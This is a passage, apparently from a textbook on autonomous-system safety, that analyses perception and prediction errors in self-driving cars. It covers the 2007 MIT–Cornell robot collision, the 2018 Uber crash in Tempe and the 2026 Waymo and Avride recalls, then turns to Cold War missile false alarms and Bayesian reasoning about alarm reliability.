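An agent's own actions can also keep an error going. If a car wrongly judges the road ahead to be clear and closes up behind a lorry, the lorry hides more of the road, and the car is less likely to discover its mistake. The agent's actions may even make a false forecast appear to come true. If a self-driving car expects a car in the next lane to cut in, it will slow down and open a gap. The other car may then cut in only because the gap is there, and the self-driving car's records would show a correct forecast.

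Many tests cannot detect these effects. In an open-loop test, the software processes a recorded drive, and its decisions do not affect what happens next. Shah and colleagues point out that such tests reset the car to its true recorded position at every step, which hides errors that would otherwise build up. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car goes where its planner sends it and continues from there.

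*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) used closed-loop tests to measure how much driving improves when detection improves. Two planners received lists of detected objects and drove for 16 seconds at a time, choosing a new path every half-second. A run succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, broke no rules and did not stall. When the planners received the true positions of all objects in view of the cameras, one succeeded in 89.7 per cent of runs and the other in only 56.8 per cent, so the weaker planner often failed even when its object list was correct. Better detection helped the stronger planner with all three detectors tested, mainly by preventing collisions, but helped the weaker one with only two. The other road users followed recorded paths, so the tests did not capture how traffic would react to the car.

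### Measuring which errors matter

Standard detection scores count a missed car the same whether it is parked 50 metres away in another lane or stopped 10 metres ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. For a phantom at distance $R$, the required deceleration is

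$$a = \frac{(v_{\text{car}} - v_{\text{phantom}})^2}{2\,[R - (v_{\text{car}} - v_{\text{phantom}})\,t]},$$

where $t$ is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 8 metres per second towards a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead would need to brake at about 1.4 m/s². Multiplying the average deceleration by the phantom's duration gives the total speed that the car would lose for no reason. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking needed at any moment during the miss.

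The two measures differ because phantoms and misses do harm in different ways. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and never called for more than gentle braking of 1.6 m/s², but it added up to a needless loss of about 26 km/h. A missed vehicle may lead to a collision if very hard braking is needed for even a moment. Braking isn't always the only way to avoid a collision, though. In one recording, the software missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 consecutive images. Stopping in time would have required braking at the physical limit, but a gentle lane change would also have avoided the vehicle.

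Kaul and colleagues applied these measures to three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public set of recorded drives. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Ranking the systems by simple counts was also misleading. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer and would have caused about 50 per cent more unnecessary slowing. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, produced only 3,440 phantom cars but missed the most real cars, including 919 critical misses against 696 for AB3DMOT. A developer choosing between BEVFusion and AB3DMOT would need to decide how many phantom cars are as bad as one missed car, the same comparison of harms as in the threshold rule.

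The share of errors that are dangerous remains very uncertain. Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues check whether the object and the self-driving car could collide within five seconds, given ordinary braking and steering. This check ignores lanes and road edges. On nuScenes, about 90 per cent of the missed cars rated critical were outside the self-driving car's path, and half of those were more than 20 metres to one side. With a stricter check, which follows only one predicted path for each vehicle, critical misses fell from 2,946 to 47, or from 23 per cent of all misses to 0.4 per cent. The stricter check may overlook collisions that would happen if someone changed course. The evaluation was open-loop, and Kaul and colleagues recommend the measures for finding errors worth investigating, not for certifying a car as safe.

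The danger of missing a hazard also depends on where the car is driving. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that moves at random between eight conditions: fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. It uses recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these conditions. In the model, the car sometimes overlooks a hazard at first, and the delay may lead to an accident. Some overlooked hazards go away on their own, for instance when the vehicle ahead speeds up again.

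The same probability of missing a hazard did most harm between intersections at speeds above 15 metres per second, but more harm at intersections when cars were slower. How often hazards arise probably explains part of this difference. In the recordings, cars began to brake while travelling above that speed 2,870 times between intersections and only twice within them. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from improving detection on fast stretches of road than at intersections.

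When the car missed 1 hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1 per cent, and of a minor one about 0.12 per cent. When it missed 1 in 10,000, both probabilities were about ten times lower. These figures can help compare conditions but not predict real accident rates. Popov and colleagues call both miss rates very optimistic, and in these runs they assumed that the car always detects the hazard after a short delay and cannot crash before then. They had no data for some other parameters, so they tried a range of values. In further runs, failures to respond properly to a detected hazard caused many more accidents than missed hazards did, but that ranking depends on the failure rates they chose.

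An agent can also check, while driving, whether more information would change its plan. In the earlier example, knowing exactly what the neighbour will do would save the smaller of the two expected costs in each row of the table. The saving peaks at 0.95, at the threshold of 4.8 per cent, and falls to 0.50 when the probability is 50 per cent. The car is much less certain about its neighbour at 50 per cent, but it has less to gain from finding out because it should clearly yield.

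Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, apply this idea to a car that can send difficult scenes to a larger AI model on a remote server. The car simulates several plausible versions of the scene and plans a path through each. If the paths are nearly the same, resolving the uncertainty would achieve little. They define the expected planning gain as

$$\text{EPG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J(\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}) - J(\mathcal{C}(\xi))}{J(\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})}\right],$$

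where $J$ is the cost of the best plan for a scene, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ is the car's cautious estimate of the scene, and $\mathcal{C}(\xi)$ is one plausible version of how it really is. The car contacts the server only if the gain outweighs the cost and delay, and if the answer should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

On a simulated route with two clusters of unfamiliar objects, a car using this method queried the server twice and finished in an average of 22.35 seconds. A car that contacted the server every 5 seconds made four queries and took 24.09 seconds. In separate tests with two unfamiliar objects, Chen and colleagues report a success rate close to 100 per cent, more than 6 per cent above the next best method. At a simulated crossroads with a slow vehicle ahead, the method cut the finishing time by 26.2 per cent because the car queried the server at the right moment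 and overtook. With one unfamiliar object or none, the fixed schedule was slightly faster.

The method can account only for uncertainty that the car's detector flags. When Chen and colleagues tested the detector on types of object it had not been trained on, it labelled 61 per cent of its detections as uncertain and the rest as confident. The simulated scenes also vary only the positions of obstacles that the car has detected. If the car has missed a pedestrian completely, that pedestrian appears in none of the scenes, and the calculated benefit of asking for help may be close to zero.

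## Self-driving cars that misjudged the road

On real roads, self-driving cars can make errors that the testers of a simulation didn't think to include. The cars also record much of what their software estimates, so after a crash investigators can sometimes compare the estimates with what was really there. The fullest comparisons come from a scrape between two university robots in 2007 and the death of a pedestrian in 2018. Much less is public about the robotaxi failures of 2026, which the companies describe mainly in short forms filed with the regulator.

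### Two robots at a junction

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless cars took part in the Urban Challenge, a race on a closed course at a former air base in Victorville, California. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the race and sent out human drivers as extra traffic. After about four and a half hours, MIT's car, Talos, collided at low speed with Cornell's car, Skynet. Both cars had minor scrapes and finished the race, and the teams then compared their logs.

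*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller et al., 2008) identifies three contributing factors. The software had trouble matching sensor readings to objects, so Skynet detected an obstacle that did not exist and Talos failed to detect that a slow car was moving. Neither car anticipated what the other would do. Both planners gave too much weight to lane boundaries and too little to the distance from other cars.

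Skynet was turning at a junction, close to some concrete barriers, when its tracker assigned readings to the wrong object and registered an obstacle in its lane that wasn't there. Skynet braked hard. The tracker deleted the false obstacle after about two seconds, but by then the planner had marked the lane as blocked, and Skynet reversed by a car's length. When it drove forward again, small errors in the laser readings made its path appear blocked a second time, and it stopped.

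Talos came up from behind and pulled out to pass on the left. Its software sorted objects into static and moving ones, without recognising which were vehicles, and counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h). MIT's engineers had set the threshold that high because a wall or a parked car can seem to move slowly as the sensor's viewpoint changes. The software barred Talos from the space in front of any object it counted as moving.

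As Talos passed, Skynet's path became clear again and Skynet set off at 1.5 metres per second. Talos's software still treated Skynet as a cluster of static objects, so it forecast no movement and steered Talos back to the right, into the space Skynet was entering. Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had been moving at more than 3 metres per second.

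Skynet's estimate of Talos was no better. Skynet's side-facing lasers gave poor positions and no speeds, so it began tracking Talos as a moving obstacle only a second before the collision. Half a second later, Talos was too close for the sensors to measure correctly, and the tracker assumed Talos would keep its speed and heading. Skynet's planner had already ignored Talos because it was outside the lane.

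About 0.55 seconds before impact, Talos's planner could no longer find a safe path. Its lane rules kept it from crossing the lane boundary, although the road was one-way and had no oncoming traffic. Fletcher and colleagues recommend that a planner relax its lane rules in an emergency and prioritize avoiding the collision.

The phantom and the undetected movement resulted from two different approaches to the same problem. Cornell's tracker estimated which readings belonged together and sometimes produced an object that wasn't there. MIT's tracker required strong evidence of movement, which kept false alarms down but made it miss slow vehicles more than once that day. About an hour and a half earlier, Talos had collided with another robot, Caroline, which was moving slowly towards it and which Talos's software had also classified as static. Later in the race, Talos turned across the path of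 a third robot that it had registered as a creeping static obstacle.

An ordinary software bug also contributed by making the lane 3 metres too wide on Talos's map. Without the extra width, the car would have queued behind the official vehicle that was following Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues attribute the bug to gaps in testing and see little in it to analyse. The 3-metre threshold was harder to fix, because a lower one would have made more stationary objects seem to move.

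Until June 2007, Talos's software tried to recognise vehicles. During one test, it briefly lost track of a car at a junction, then detected it again and gave it a new identification number. The software therefore treated the car as a new arrival, and Talos went ahead out of turn. After that, MIT stopped trying to recognise vehicles. Several other teams had their software mark any object that had once moved, so that it would not mistake a car waiting in a queue for part of the fixed surroundings.

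### The crash in Tempe, second by second

In 2018, software that discarded an object's tracking history contributed to a death. At 9:58 pm on 18 March, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 72 km/h under the control of Uber's software, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

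| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane | None |
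| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was more than 100 metres away, and the system reported no fault during the trip. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road.

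The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from how objects of that class usually move. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It had no typical path for objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It changed the woman's class repeatedly, each time dropping the positions that showed she was moving sideways.

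When the class stayed the same briefly, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software built up a short history but combined it with the wrong expectation, so it predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car. A simple tracker that ignored classes and extended her recent movement would probably have done better. The software could predict that someone away from a crosswalk would cross the road, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes its failure to do so here to a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

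At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to pass to her right, which would have worked if she had been standing still. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that, and the software detected an emergency. It then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had built in because they worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

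When the second was up, another rule applied. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. The car hit her at about 63 km/h, having slowed mostly for a turn at the next junction.

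By rough calculation, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 metres away, so a correct forecast would still have left room to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away. The police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

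The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. It reasoned that a test system will have limitations, so the danger depends on how the company guards against them. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

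Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the software reclassifies it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

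A driving system that has been in a collision has to work out what kind it was before it moves the car. Pulling over is sensible after two cars have scraped each other, because it clears the road, but if a person is under the car, it can turn a survivable injury into a fatal one. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet (about 6 metres), according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

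### Lane changes in Dallas and Austin

Cars in a commercial fleet have now had crashes closely resembling the textbook's example of a car that changes lane into another vehicle. Avride supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas and tests its cars in Austin. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride cars on 6 May 2026. In every crash, the software was driving and a safety monitor was in the driver's seat.

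NHTSA's investigators watched videos of all the crashes. Off the Kuff's *Another robotaxi company with accident problems* reproduces their list of what went wrong. Cars changed lanes into vehicles beside them or into those vehicles' paths. They failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead, or for vehicles moving into their lane. They hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. In the only crash with a reported injury, in Dallas in December 2025, an Avride car clipped the open door of a parked pickup truck and slightly hurt one of its occupants.

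In another Dallas crash, an Avride car merged into a van while avoiding a truck, according to *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026). The detector may have missed the van or put it in the wrong place. The software may also have located the van correctly but expected it to slow down, or estimated the danger fairly but accepted too small a gap.

NHTSA hasn't said publicly which of these happened. It wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". "Assertiveness" suggests that the car predicted others would give way or accepted small gaps, more than that it failed to detect the vehicle next to it, but "insufficient competence" could cover any of these.

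Avride disputes some of the blame. In *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, the company says that many of the events began with other road users' actions and that in most cases its car was travelling at low speed. It also says that incidents have become steadily rarer relative to the distance driven. But in August 2026 it recalled the software in 223 vehicles. The Machine Record quotes the recall as covering software that may change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, but the quoted description doesn't give a cause.

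### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo decided to recall the software in 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, any of them might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

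The car had therefore detected the water. A camera can detect the water's surface, but the software has to infer the depth. The software may have underestimated the chance of deep water. Or it may have estimated the chance correctly and continued because the threshold for stopping was too high, like the car in the earlier example that does not brake for a faint shape at the roadside. The filing does not establish which happened.

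Slowing down is often a good response to uncertainty, because it gives a car time to collect more readings. It helps less with floodwater if the car can't tell how deep the water is until it has driven in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers a similar failure to respond properly to a detected hazard, in which Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then moved off too soon.

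Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, without changing how the software responded to water. This approach relied on the company to predict where and when floods would occur, instead of on the car to judge the water it encountered. In May, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and Waymo suspended its service in Dallas and five other cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026).

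### Closed lanes on the motorway

In six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a slip road and into motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

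Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that during a ride in May, the car sped up while there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo gives two explanations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), either or both of which may apply. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. The first would be an error of perception, but the second could have happened even if the software had recognised the zone, because it might still have ranked the cones as the lesser danger. Waymo states more plainly that the cars in the Phoenix incidents did not recognise the closure signs.

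Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and listed all of them as having the defect. That shared defect may explain why seven cars made the same mistake on the same day.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to the motorways on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, but neither of these changes would help a car that did not suspect it was in one. Waymo added some protection that did not depend on the car's detection, such as identifying planned roadworks better in advance.

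On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. If the software registered the police only as slow vehicles, overtaking them would have been reasonable, but no public document shows how it classified them.

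On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways. The agency called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incursion happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective action, according to ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended motorway service in its other markets.

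California's ban on Waymo driving on freeways will last until the company can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars may still use ordinary streets in the state (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

### Perception, prediction and the decision to act

Skynet's phantom obstacle was an error of perception, and so, according to Waymo, was the failure to recognise closure signs in Phoenix. The crashes with the fullest records are harder to classify because an error at one step caused another. Talos's software located Skynet but classified it as static, so it did not forecast Skynet's movement. Uber's software detected the woman in good time but kept changing how it classified her, which made each forecast wrong. In both cases, improving only the forecasting would not have fixed the classification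 errors that caused the wrong predictions.

The software had detected the hazard both before the crash in Tempe and before the car in San Antonio entered the water, so better sensors would probably not have prevented either incident. In Tempe, the software needed to predict correctly where the woman was going, and in San Antonio it needed either a better estimate of the water's depth or a lower threshold for stopping. The cars' decision rules may also have been at fault in some of the Avride crashes and in the Bay Area construction zones.

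Engineers had also made both Talos and the Uber car slow to react in order to reduce false alarms, through the speed threshold in Talos and the one-second delay in the Uber car. These rules made the cars less able to respond when the danger was real. People were on hand to make up for this, but they acted too late. DARPA's staff paused Talos by radio 0.4 seconds before its collision, and Uber's operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before hers. Among the 16 Avride crashes, Jones found only one report of a monitor trying to intervene.

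The explanations also differ in how far outsiders can check them. MIT and Cornell published their cars' estimates alongside what happened, and the NTSB obtained Uber's data. For Waymo's failures, the public has the company's own summary on an NHTSA form. The form's space for the cause of the defect is blank in both the flooding and the construction-zone filings.

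## False attacks in missile warning and air defence

In Victorville and Tempe, the people who could have overruled the car acted too late. Missile-warning officers have more time, since a missile can take half an hour to arrive, and part of their job is to question what the computers report. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet officers recognised that several reported attacks were false before anyone fired. Air-defence crews must decide much faster, and some of their mistakes have killed people.

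The warning systems of that period applied rules and thresholds written by engineers and did not learn from data, so they were not AI in the modern sense. But they did have to infer from indirect evidence whether an attack was under way, and their failures show what can happen when a machine gets this wrong.

### From sensor to launch order

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the American system of the time. The Senate's armed services committee had asked Hart and Goldwater, both US senators, to investigate. Satellites detected the infrared light of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile a few minutes later. Computers analysed the readings and sent the results to four command posts. The main one belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado that watches for air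 and missile attacks. Another belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The Pentagon had the other two, one of them a reserve post in Maryland.

When a signal looked ambiguous or threatening, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president, but none had ever taken place.

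A sensor sensitive enough to catch every launch also picks up natural infrared light. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless launches, changes to the sensors and these natural signals. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America.

Engineers can reduce false alarms, but doing so usually delays the warning. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that American satellites detect infrared wavelengths that the lower atmosphere absorbs. The absorption blocks most of the sunlight reflected from low clouds, but it also hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, about a minute after launch. Computers then compare each square kilometre with the same square 10 seconds earlier and later. A missile will usually have moved in that time, while most natural flashes will have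 stayed in place.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the Soviet Union, but one fired from a submarine can arrive much sooner. On 3 October 1979, an American radar picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit and reported a submarine missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, at four in the morning. He later said that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). (The archive is a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents.)

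The Soviet Union put more steps between a warning and a launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how a warning passed from the satellite centre to the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and finally the General Staff. If the alarm seemed valid, the country's leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order. Without this command, the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

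### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a Soviet attack, and warning screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. American missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American nonprofit.

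Press reports at the time said a staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also attributes the alarm to test data in the live system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that months of tests had not reproduced the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

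Officers checked the display against the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. They could not rely on finding something odd in the display itself, because a simulated attack is designed to look like a real one.

The false attack of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. At about 2:26 am, a display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

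Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had not detected any missiles, the numbers on the displays did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four posts, as well as through NORAD.

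Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers did not notice because they had no display of what the equipment was sending.

The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, attributes a six-second false warning on 28 May to the same equipment. After the alarm of 3 June, engineers changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error. On 6 June, the error returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The new software did not identify it at once, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later changed the format of its test messages and gave its officers a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told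 its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct readings before alerting the crews.

Hart and Goldwater conclude that the June alarms did not bring the United States close to nuclear war. Starting the bombers' engines was a small, reversible precaution, so it made sense even when an attack was unlikely. But the other side may detect such precautions and take them for preparations to attack. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, a US defence official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

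The political scientist Scott Sagan is also less reassured. He argues that officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious dispute with Moscow. Hart and Goldwater instead question whether officers who had just received a stream of nonsense could have recognised a real attack straight after it.

### The satellite alarm of 1983

In the American alarms, the sensors were right and the errors arose later in the warning system. In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the computer gave a false warning because the satellite data were misleading.

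Shortly after midnight, the computer at a satellite centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had his crew check the equipment and software for malfunctions. They found none, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Podvig gives several reasons for this judgement. The operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely and expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system, which had formally entered service only the previous December, produced false alarms.

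Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields from the side, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that they could look for rising missiles against black space instead of sunlit cloud. But Forden and colleagues worked out that, when the alarm sounded, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line, which can happen near the autumn equinox. They infer that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight straight at the sensors. This explanation fits the finding of a Soviet commission, which reportedly blamed the software for misreading the signal in difficult lighting.

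The algorithm had therefore made an ordinary state-estimation error by attributing a real infrared signal to the wrong cause. The five reported launches were also weaker evidence of an attack than they appeared, because one effect of the sunlight could have produced all five reports.

In Podvig's account, the alarm appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment. Petrov later said that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, according to the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit. People often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), an information site that Podvig runs, counts at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's centre. The most drastic response available to the leaders was the preliminary command, and even after that they would have waited for nuclear explosions before going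 further.

This makes a nuclear war on that night very unlikely, but Petrov's report still mattered. The system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment, so he needed courage to contradict it. He could not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the alarm.

### What one alarm shows

Petrov was right to give weight to how unlikely a surprise attack was. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. If the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives

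$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.000001}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1 per cent. A million days would bring about one attack and a thousand false alarms, so nearly every alarm would be false even though the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

Suppose a second system has the same error rates, and its false alarms are independent of the first system's. Only about one of the first system's thousand false alarms would coincide with a false alarm from the second. When both systems raise an alarm, an attack is therefore about as likely as two coinciding false alarms.

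In a crisis, leaders might reasonably put the chance of an attack on a given day at one in a thousand. A single alarm then has the same effect as two alarms on an ordinary day.

| Chance of an attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.8% | 99.9% |

The sensors are equally accurate in both rows, and only the prior probability of an attack differs. That prior comes from a political judgement about the adversary, which may be wrong. So the same false alarm is more dangerous when tension is high.

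These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has a record of nuclear attacks from which to calculate the prior. The assumed false-alarm rate is probably too low for 1980. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in about 18 months, none involving an attack, which is about seven times the assumed rate. Besides the two NORAD alarms and the falling rocket, the list includes a Soviet training exercise on 15 March 1980. The system correctly detected four missiles launched from a submarine force near the Kuril Islands, but its forecast of where one of them might land was unusual enough to need checking.

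As in the lane change, how sure leaders should be before they launch depends on the harm each mistake would do. If striking back at an imaginary attack is 99 times as bad as holding fire during a real one, they should launch only when the probability of an attack exceeds 99 per cent. In the example, the probability after a single alarm is far below this, even in a crisis.

A country can also make waiting less dangerous. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders could therefore wait for proof of an attack before launching. If leaders expect to lose their missiles unless they launch at once, failing to detect a real attack is far worse for them, and they may act on weaker evidence.

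The United States added an option to launch under attack to its nuclear war plan in the late 1970s. In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive, Odom objected that the electronic warning systems were not good enough to establish that American missiles were under attack. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argues that the option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

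### Why two kinds of sensor

The 49.5 per cent in the table holds only if the two systems make errors independently. If the second system is another satellite of the same design, whatever causes a false alarm in the first may also cause one in the second. If that happens half the time, a double alarm on an ordinary day raises the chance of an attack to only about 0.2 per cent, hardly more than a single alarm does.

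Warning systems are designed to confirm an alert with sensors that detect different physical effects, a practice engineers call dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud may look like missile exhaust to a satellite, but it doesn't affect radar. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack. An infrared sensor watching Soviet missile fields would probably not have detected a matching signal.

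A lack of confirmation can be just as informative. In the crisis example, one alarm raises the chance of an attack to about 50 per cent. If a second, independent system that would detect 99 per cent of attacks reports nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* lists four serious false alarms, including one in 1983 caused by a satellite error. In the other three, officers decided not to respond because satellites showed no massive attack.

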